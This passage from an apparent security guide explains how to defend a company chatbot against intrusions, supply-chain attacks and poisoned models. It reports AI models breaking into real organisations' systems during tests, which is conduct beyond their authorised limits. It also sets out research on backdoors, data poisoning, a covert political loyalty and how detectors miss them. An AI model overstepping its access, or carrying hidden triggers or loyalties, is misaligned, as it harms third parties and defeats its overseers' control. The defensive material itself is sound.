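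The chain should also find out whether its staff notice the attacks. Of the companies in Hacktron's image campaign, only Shopify noticed, Trent reports, despite thousands of malformed images and crashing programs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests that it had wrongly believed had no internet access. Two of the three had not detected it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. When OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face that month, the company's own monitoring caught them, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

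Outside researchers can find flaws that a company's own tests miss, but they need to know what they may test. Their legal position depends on the terms the company sets. Price regards McKinsey's published disclosure policy as authorisation for CodeWall's work, but Kiledjian doubts that it clearly covered a live database. OpenAI's reward programme excluded the forum that Hacktron used to get in. A programme should cover every site that shares the company's login, because attackers will ignore its limits. In November OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A pharmacy can't match that, but it can publish an address for reports and make sure someone reads them.

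The two intrusions took such different routes that few of these measures would have worked against both.

| Defence | Effect on CodeWall's route into Lilli | Effect on Hacktron's route into OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on every endpoint | Stops it, unless the intruder also has an employee's login | None: the forum has to accept files from the public |
| Separate, read-only prompts | Leaves the chat logs exposed but stops anyone rewriting the prompts | None: the route led to the code repository |
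| Signed prompts | The server rejects a rewritten prompt | None |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | None: the agent needed no token | Confines the intruder to the forum |
| Separate staff accounts | None | Protects employees and the repository, but not customers' accounts |
| Continuous testing | Could find the flaw earlier, if the tests cover field names | Could find the outdated library or the excessive permissions |

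Authentication would have stopped CodeWall's agent, and narrower tokens would have kept Hacktron out of OpenAI's accounts. An up-to-date image library would have blocked Hacktron's way into the forum. If the pharmacy has time for only two of the six measures this month, read-only prompts and narrow tokens are probably the best choice, because they limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

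### How quickly a defender has to act

Both companies had long-known kinds of security weakness, and AI made exploiting them much quicker and cheaper. Pedhapati told CBS News that with newer models he could probably repeat in less than a day what had taken his team nearly three days. Published fixes are a particular problem because they show attackers what was wrong. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), says AI can turn a fix into a working attack in 30 minutes.

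Suppose the pharmacy chain installs fixes every 30 days, and fixes come out at random times in between. A fix then waits 15 days on average to be installed. If attackers need 60 days to build an attack from a fix, the chain always installs the fix before the attack is ready. If they need three days, the chain is exposed after 90% of fixes, and the average exposure across all fixes is about 12 days. Weekly installation reduces those figures to 57% and just over one day. Daily installation prevents any exposure to attackers who need three days, but attackers who need only 30 minutes still have nearly half a day on average.

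These figures assume that an attacker starts work as soon as the fix appears and targets the pharmacy, which is more plausible when an intrusion costs $20.

A bad update can break the chatbot, so operators who update quickly need automated tests good enough to approve a routine update within a day. They also can't wait for a fix to be labelled urgent before installing it. According to Trent, nobody had marked the image library's fix as a security patch.

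When a fix has to wait, staff can block the weak part, for example by turning off picture uploads. The Hacker News reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Cisco launched Shirudo, a tool that lets AI agents write temporary protective rules for Linux servers while staff test the permanent fix.

A system can also become easier to attack without changing. OpenAI's forum was no weaker on 25 July than two days earlier, but a stronger model had come out in between. The pharmacy should therefore repeat its attack tests whenever a much more capable model appears, using that model if it can get access.

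Defenders can benefit from the same advances. OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix weaknesses with Codex's help, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. But people still have to deal with the flaws the models find. In March 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, paused one for open-source software because volunteers couldn't fix flaws as fast as researchers reported them. The Hacker News adds that some AI-written reports describe flaws that don't exist.

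McKinsey and OpenAI both responded quickly once notified, but CodeWall's agent had needed only two hours to get in. At 3 a.m. the pharmacy can't count on a person to react in that time. Its server should automatically revoke a token that suddenly requests thousands of records. This will sometimes cut off a legitimate program during a busy period, and customers won't be able to look up their orders until someone restores its access.

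## Securing third-party code and the build pipeline

An attacker who can't get into the live chatbot may still be able to change the software before the company releases it. The pharmacy chain's developers wrote only a small part of the code on their chat server. Most of the code is packages, ready-made software that other people publish on public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Packages rely on other packages, so a developer who asks for five may end up installing 80. The build pipeline fetches them automatically and runs some of their code, often on a machine that also holds passwords and signing keys. A hostile change to one package can therefore reach the chain's customers without anyone changing the chain's own repository.

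An attacker can also tamper with a build step so that clean source code produces altered software, or break into the repository of a company that supplies the chatbot. Attackers used all of these routes against AI products between July 2025 and May 2026.

### OpenAI's two incidents in 2026

On 31 March 2026, hackers took over a developer's account and published two infected versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. An automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them that day. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, from the unrelated news outlet Axios, reports that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

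The workflow was used in signing OpenAI's Mac apps, including the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex. It had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI as an app's maker, and to the credentials for notarisation, Apple's automated check of an app before release. A thief with both could have distributed a fake ChatGPT app that looked genuine.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to two settings in a workflow. The workflow referred to a component by a floating tag, a label such as "latest" that the component's owner can move to new code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which always identifies the same code. It also set no minimum release age for packages, so it accepted a brand-new one.

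OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow ran the malware and loaded the certificate. The company replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, broken into its systems or altered its software.

Six weeks later, on 11 May, attackers published infected versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building web interfaces. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it then got into some of the company's private code repositories and copied a limited number of credentials. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS, Windows and Android apps. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to introduce software to check where packages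 came from and a minimum release age for them, but the two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Again, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials.

Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and "no evidence" can mean that nobody kept the right records, but OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm each time. It also says it checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes. That is a stronger claim, but OpenAI doesn't describe how it checked. A security commentator quoted by VentureBeat (2026) thought the new certificates were the most revealing detail, because a company replaces them when an attack may have reached its signing keys as well as its source code.

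OpenAI allowed about a month before revoking the old certificates in each case. It announced the Axios incident on 10 April and set the Mac certificate's revocation for 8 May. After the TanStack attack, it announced on 13 May that it would revoke the next one on 12 June. Once OpenAI revokes a certificate, macOS blocks new downloads and launches of every app signed with it, including genuine ones, so users needed time to update. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so that a Mac would block a fake app unless its user overrode the protection. OpenAI accepted the small risk that some users would do so, and promised to revoke sooner if it saw any misuse. The delay seems reasonable while nobody has found a fake app, but it would be hard to defend if someone did.

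### How attackers got into TanStack and LiteLLM

Rapid7 describes how the TanStack attackers combined three known weaknesses in the project's use of GitHub Actions, a service that runs build steps automatically. They didn't need a developer's password. They submitted a pull request from their own copy of the code, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the main project's privileges. Their code left poisoned files in a cache, where builds store files for reuse. The project's unmodified release workflow later loaded those files, which let the attackers read a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory. They used the token to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

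Attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, and through it attacked LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a chatbot use models from many different companies. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build did not pin Trivy to a known version. All the build steps also shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the infected scanner could read them.

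On 24 March 2026 the attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was clean, so a customer who read it would have found nothing wrong. The malware searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, including during installation, before the customer had used LiteLLM. VentureBeat reports that the attack spread to Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Mercor lost four terabytes of data.

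### Amazon Q, Drift and Mistral

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as a code editor extension. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token from the extension's build settings to commit malicious code to its public repository. The token had excessive permissions. The pipeline automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distributed to customers. AWS reported in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error stopped the code from working. Tenable adds that the code was meant to call the assistant's command-line tool, which can act on the developer's machine.

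In the Drift breach of August 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens to export companies' Salesforce data. The breach had started months earlier in a code repository. According to the summary of Mandiant's investigation in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June to copy repositories, add a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other systems. The summary mentions no change to the chatbot itself, so for Drift's customers this was a theft. But setting up workflows without permission is tampering with the build pipeline, and it might let an intruder alter the next release. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

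In May 2026, attackers stole code from Mistral, a French AI company, and published altered versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models, after the TanStack malware infected a developer's device. Mistral (2026) found that the npm versions couldn't run their malicious code because they referred to a missing file. The PyPI version worked and stole credentials from Linux machines.

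TeamPCP, the group that researchers also blame for the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks, then advertised 450 of Mistral's private repositories for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral said the attackers had compromised a code management system but had not reached its core repositories, hosted services or user data. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* lists the archive names from the advertisement, and they suggest that the archives contain internal tools for training and running models. If the names are accurate, Mistral's description of the archives as non-critical looks optimistic.

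A company can't undo the theft of source code the way it can replace a stolen password. Australian police arrested two alleged core members of TeamPCP on 26 August, according to *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026), but Mistral's code was on sale again in September. Mistral denied a new breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that the code looked a lot like the code leaked in May.

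| Incident | What the attackers altered | What they read or stole | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | The Axios library, but no OpenAI software | Probably nothing; a signing certificate was within reach | A minimum release age |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | TanStack's packages, but no OpenAI software | Credentials from private repositories that also held certificates | A minimum release age on every device |
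| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two releases on PyPI, but not the source code | LiteLLM's publishing credentials, then its users' credentials | Pinning the scanner and keeping credentials away from it |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The source code and one release | Nothing reported | A build token that can't change the source |
| Drift, March to August 2025 | Workflows on GitHub, but not the chatbot as far as anyone has reported | Source code, access tokens and customers' data | Unclear, since the way in is unexplained |
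| Mistral, May 2026 | Ten versions of its client packages | Private source code | A minimum release age on the developer's device |

### Pinning packages to exact hashes

If the pharmacy's developers ask for "LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later", the installer normally takes the newest version available. Many developers leave the version open like this. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a poisoned version.

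A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package the chatbot uses, including packages that other packages bring in. If the registry supplies a file with different contents, the hash doesn't match and the installation stops. A list of version numbers alone would miss a replaced file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that "pip freeze", a command many developers use to record their dependencies, lists only the versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-packaged copy of the program, pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says customers who ran the image were unaffected.

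Developers also need to pin the versions of the tools that build the chatbot. OpenAI's floating tag and LiteLLM's unpinned scanner were both in build steps, where developers may forget that they are running other people's code.

Developers' own machines are harder to cover. *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, by the AI research company FutureSearch, shows that one of its engineers had pinned an old, safe version of LiteLLM in the company's project. A plug-in in the engineer's code editor still fetched the poisoned version, along with dozens of other packages. The pharmacy should therefore set its rules for the whole machine, not just for each project.

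Pinning also doesn't verify that the chosen version is safe, so developers who update the lock file during an attack can pin the malware.

### What a one-day wait would have done

Most package installers can refuse any release younger than a chosen age. The pharmacy needs to know how long the poisoned LiteLLM was available to judge whether a minimum age of one day is enough, but the published figures differ. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes. FutureSearch first calculated 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI, which runs the registry, later reported 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

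PyPI's figures are more convincing. The first poisoned version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and the FutureSearch engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the second at 11:58, 79 minutes later. The engineer could not have done this if PyPI had blocked both versions after 46 minutes. PyPI also received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, when the engineer emailed.

According to PyPI's figures, people and machines downloaded the malware about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, so nearly half of them were fetching whatever version was newest. There were fewer victims than the 119,000 downloads, because one company's build server may install the same package many times a day.

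If the pharmacy's installer had required package versions to be at least 24 hours old, it would not have installed either version, because PyPI blocked both within 2 hours and 32 minutes of their release. The same rule would have kept out Mistral's npm packages, which were available for 3 hours and 8 minutes, and the Telnyx package, which was poisoned in the same campaign as LiteLLM and was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

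But waiting only helps if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. FutureSearch's engineer noticed it because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself, until 11,000 processes had frozen the engineer's laptop. If everyone had waited a day, no laptop would have frozen that morning, and the discovery might have taken longer. But security companies scan new packages without waiting, and VentureBeat reports that one, StepSecurity, detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. Waiting is therefore still useful even if everyone does it, though it is less effective against malware designed to do nothing for its first week.

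### What the same wait costs for an urgent fix

In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a serious flaw in how the program checked access keys. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the flaw let attackers read and possibly change LiteLLM's database, and that attacks began within days of the disclosure.

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs LiteLLM on a server that strangers can reach, and the fix is released at the same time as the warning. If the chain waits one day to install the fix, attackers who need three days to build an attack will be too late, but those who need only 30 minutes will have 23 and a half hours to use it. With a three-day wait, the example PyPI uses, the slower attackers would be ready just as the fix is installed, and the faster ones would have almost three days.

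The chain can avoid most of this problem by exempting security fixes from the wait. If it receives 100 new releases a year and four are urgent, applying the wait to everything leaves known holes open for four days a year. Exempting the four urgent releases eliminates those four days, and the wait still covers the other 96. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating packages, already skip the wait for security updates by default.

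An attacker could exploit the exception by presenting malware as an urgent fix. Before skipping the wait, a developer should confirm that a published security warning names the new version and that the version appears in the project's repository. The poisoned LiteLLM releases would have failed the second test, because FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) found no matching release on GitHub. The check might take half an hour, and the chain can block the vulnerable part of its server in the meantime.

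Some fixes will miss the exception because nobody has labelled them urgent, as happened with the image library on OpenAI's forum. So one day is probably a better general setting for a public chatbot than one week.

### Keeping signing keys out of the build

A build runs code written by hundreds of strangers, so the machine that runs it should hold no keys or other secrets worth stealing. The pharmacy can divide the work between two machines. The first fetches the packages, runs the tests and produces the finished software, without access to any keys. It passes the finished file to the second, which runs no third-party packages and whose only job is to request a signature once a named person has approved the release. As with the signed system prompt, the private key stays in a separate service, which returns only signatures.

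This arrangement would have kept the certificate away from the infected Axios library. It would also have helped OpenAI in May, when the certificates were in code repositories that two employees' devices could access. A signing service can still sign malware, though, if a compromised package alters the file before it reaches the second machine.

Dholakia and Jaff describe similar changes at LiteLLM, which is separating its tests, security scans and publishing so that an infected scanner can't read a publishing password. LiteLLM is also replacing permanent passwords with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, in which the registry gives a particular build workflow a short-lived token.

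Trusted Publishers would have left the LiteLLM attackers no password to steal, but FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* probably goes too far in saying that it would have prevented the attack. TanStack used the same kind of scheme on npm, and its attackers took the temporary token from the build machine's memory and used it immediately. Short-lived tokens work best when the publishing step runs on a clean machine that doesn't load files left by other builds.

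### Recording where a release came from

A provenance record is a signed statement of how somebody built a piece of software. It lists the source repository, the commit, the workflow and the hash of the finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for these records and for the systems that produce them. Sigstore is a free set of tools for signing software and recording the signatures in a public log. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images with Sigstore's Cosign tool, and companies can sign model files in much the same way.

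The pharmacy's build pipeline can check each record against a rule, such as requiring a package to come from its usual repository and workflow. Attackers who upload a file directly to the registry, as they did with LiteLLM, can't produce a matching record. The rule works only for projects that publish records, so the pharmacy should also treat a release as suspicious if earlier versions had a record and the new one doesn't.

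All 84 infected TanStack packages passed this kind of check. They carried valid records at SLSA Build Level 3, a demanding grade, because the project's genuine workflow had produced them. VentureBeat notes that such a record, like a signature, shows only where a package came from. It relays advice to tie publishing rights to a particular branch and workflow, not just a repository. That is sensible, but it might not have stopped this attack, which by VentureBeat's account went through the correct workflow.

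Reproducible builds can reveal tampering that a provenance record misses. Two machines that share no cache or passwords build the software from the same commit and compare the hashes of the results. If one machine has loaded poisoned files, its result will differ. The comparison works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file, so developers have to remove varying data such as the timestamps that many tools insert automatically. This can take weeks for an old project.

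The pharmacy could start with a simpler check, comparing the list of files in each release with the list in the repository. After its incident, LiteLLM similarly compared the contents of its releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found them clean. Such a comparison can also catch mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a 59.8-megabyte file with its coding tool Claude Code, and readers used it to find 513,000 lines of source code, including system prompts. VentureBeat suggests stopping any build whose size changes unexpectedly.

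The malicious code in Amazon Q was in the source, so neither provenance nor a reproducible build would have caught it. Any machine building from that source would have produced the same bad release. Only a person or program that examined the change before release could have stopped it, but the pipeline included it automatically.

### Checking the chat widget in the customer's browser

A line of code in the pharmacy chain's web page makes each customer's browser fetch the chat widget from the supplier's server. A change on that server therefore reaches customers immediately, without passing through the chain's build pipeline. Attackers stole card details this way through chat widgets at Ticketmaster and Delta.

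Subresource integrity lets the browser check the file before running it. The chain tests a version of the widget, computes its hash and adds the hash to the line on its web page. The customer's browser computes the hash of the file it downloads and runs the file only if the two hashes match. If someone has altered the file, the chat window doesn't appear. The check is free and takes a few milliseconds.

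The hash check also blocks the supplier's legitimate updates. If the supplier updates the widget without warning, the chat window disappears from the pharmacy's website until someone tests the new file and changes the hash. The chain should ask the supplier for a widget with a version number in its address and a promise never to change that version's contents.

Many widgets consist of a small loader that fetches the rest of the program. Subresource integrity checks the loader but not the files it fetches. Drift seems to have worked this way, since customers installed a short piece of code that loaded the chatbot from the company's servers. The pharmacy can put such a widget in a separate frame that can't read the rest of the page. It should also leave the widget off the payment page, where an altered copy could do the most harm.

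## Protecting the model and its training data

An engineer can read the changed lines in a package or a widget, but a model's file holds billions of numbers. Even a short round of further training can slightly change a large share of them, whether it teaches the model the pharmacy's opening hours or a hidden fault. Comparing the old and new files shows that they differ, but not whether the update was legitimate.

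A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in the file or its metadata, and that the code runs as soon as a server loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they don't detect altered weights, because weights contain no code to recognise.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

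Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models by their purpose into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less intelligent or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. Developers usually notice sabotage because the model does worse on routine tests, but it still happens. In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training.

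Subversion has three levels of severity. Systematic bias, such as favouring one government's views, is the mildest because evaluators can find it by asking many questions on the subject, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The most serious is a secret loyalty, in which the model itself plans how to advance the attacker's interests, without needing a trigger and in situations the attacker never foresaw.

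Researchers have demonstrated bias and backdoors many times in the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite a case outside it, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past the model's safety rules. This case is weaker evidence than the laboratory work because their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

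Secret loyalties in the full sense are still only predicted. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but that later models might soon have them. Models have become much more capable since, so the limits of those earlier models are little reassurance to developers now.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already built something in between. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained models of three sizes to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even by violence. They did this in about 70% of new test conversations of that kind, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. The models had learned a pattern from examples and weren't making plans of their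 own. This behaviour was much harder to teach than a plain backdoor. The training set contained about 60,000 conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. The attacker doesn't have to break into the AI company, because models learn from enormous amounts of public text. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text. Under that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training data is more than most attackers could write.

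In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

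Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The leading commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents can corrupt any chatbot on the market, but a developer can't count on a large quantity of clean data for protection.

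Filtering the data offers limited protection because an attacker can plant more poisoned documents to compensate. If a filter removes 999 of every 1,000, the attacker has to plant 250,000 instead of 250. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a very large model this would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text. A stricter filter would catch more poisoned documents, but it would also remove more good text, which would make the model worse.

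Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on them, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a test question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

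Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists work by providing a contrast. Every example in the first batch has both the name and the task of listing numbers, so nothing links German to the name in particular. The added lists have the same task without the name or the German, so only the name can explain the difference.

The effect was smaller with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of a model gaming its tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding clean examples to the training data raised this to 15.7%, while the rate without the trigger stayed at about 4%.

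In all of their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on data they had made themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial training. But the possibility undermines the common-sense precaution of checking a purchased batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone. A developer might find nothing wrong with the test model, then create a backdoor by adding the batch to the rest of the training data. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the full mixture.

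### Signing the weights and checking them at every load

During training, developers save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. They should sign each copy immediately, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. The private key belongs in a separate service, as it does for prompts and software releases. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to authorise a model before it goes live, and a log of who approved it and what tests it had passed. The signature should cover every file that the server loads with the weights, including settings and adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without altering the main file.

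The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard behind it. The chipmaker NVIDIA has used this standard since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on signing models automatically when their makers upload them. Automatic signing is convenient, but it protects a model only after upload, so an intruder who had taken over the maker's account could upload a poisoned model and get a valid signature for it.

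Each time a server loads the model, it should recompute the hash and refuse to start if the signature doesn't match. A model with 8 billion parameters typically takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a server that can hash one gigabyte a second needs about 16 seconds to hash it. Larger models take longer, though the server can divide the file and hash the parts at the same time. An intruder might still change the weights in the server's memory after loading, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is in use, ideally through hardware that enforces it.

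These checks detect a swapped file, a damaged download or an altered copy, but not a model that someone poisoned before the developer signed it, because its hash will still match.

A fixed hash can't be used to check the model during training, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could repeat one and compare the results, but this needs more research. Saving a copy of the model at every step is hardly practical, even for a small model. If each copy were 16 gigabytes, 100,000 training steps would take 1.6 million gigabytes of storage.

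### Recording the data and restricting late changes

For each item of training data, the developer should record where it came from, when the company collected it, and a hash of the collected copy. If an AI model wrote the item, the record should name the model, because one model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to that trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, was behind the German experiment. It occurs when both models derive from the same original, so a developer should be especially careful with text from its own models. The log should also list every filter and edit that staff have applied.

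Records of where training data came from and which models used it are useful once something else has raised suspicion of tampering. They don't reveal the tampering themselves, since a poisoned web page has an address and a date like any other. Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI companies, was among the victims of the LiteLLM attack. If the intruders had altered any of that data, Mercor's customers would have needed to know which of their models were trained on it.

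The data for the last stages of training needs the tightest control. It comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less carefully than text from the web, and an insider can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. A second person should approve any change to this data, and the developer should verify the hash of the approved set just before training starts.

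Some companies train their chatbots on users' ratings, which gives outsiders a way to tamper with the model. A group of users could coax bad answers out of a chatbot and then give them a thumbs-up. The developer can limit how much any one account's ratings count, but that won't stop someone who controls thousands of accounts.

The filters need the same protection as the data, because an employee who weakens a filter can let poisoned examples through without editing the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work among teams so that few people know the whole system. They admit that this slows the work and gives more power to the few who do. An easier measure is to add known bad examples to the data from time to time and check that the filters remove them.

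Approval rules stop one dishonest employee from adding poison alone, but they do little if the reviewer can't recognise it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets. Where 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the most worrying rating were poisoned. Where 3.125% was poisoned, one of three was. This is encouraging, because finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the poison showed a chatbot urging people towards violence, which is easier to recognise than poison hidden in a list of numbers, where a reviewer would see nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. And if only 0.00016% of the text is poisoned, a random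 sample of 100 documents will almost never include any poison.

### Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

The simplest test is to ask the model questions. If 5% of its answers were biased, 2,000 varied questions would produce about 100 biased answers. But suppose a poisoned model gives a dangerous dose only when a customer mentions a certain medicine and a certain town together, which happens in one conversation in a million. The same 2,000 questions would have about a 0.2% chance of triggering the fault. At 100,000 conversations a day, a customer would trigger it about every ten days.

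Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, with 30 attempts for each. None exposed a model's loyalty to a politician unless the tester already knew which politician it favoured, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

A developer can also examine the model's weights for signs of a backdoor. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, settled on two methods after several years of work, according to its final report by Reese and colleagues. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor get lost in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off bad behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

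Detection also depended on how reliably the backdoor worked. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. An attacker who accepts occasional success may therefore be harder to catch, but the sample was small, and in an earlier round on question answering, unreliable backdoors were almost as easy to detect as reliable ones.

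Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken the backdoor, but the developer can't be certain that none of it remains. Restoring a signed copy from before the poisoning is safer, if the records are good enough to identify one.

Newer detectors have similar limits. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so Microsoft's scanner extracts text from the model and searches it for likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

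Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that applied the idea behind the scanner's first step to a different kind of backdoor, which involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to that obsession.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful search tried some 24,000 words and word fragments as possible triggers and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This test was easier than a real search, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list and knew where in the question to insert it. Another of their backdoors turned the model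 hostile whenever a conversation concerned a particular person. It needed no special word, so such a list would not help find it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

A shift in a model's score on a standard test of truthfulness can be a useful warning sign of poisoning. Some poisoned models in the study scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than matching clean models. A developer with earlier versions to compare can run this test cheaply, though a legitimate update might also change the score.

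*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reported a method that reads part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight other models, whose training included a penalty that disturbed the signal, traces of the trigger remained but the method no longer ranked it first overall. Attackers can also read about detectors, so a developer should stop a release if a scan finds signs of a backdoor but treat a clean scan as only weak reassurance.

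### What a deployer can do with a rented model

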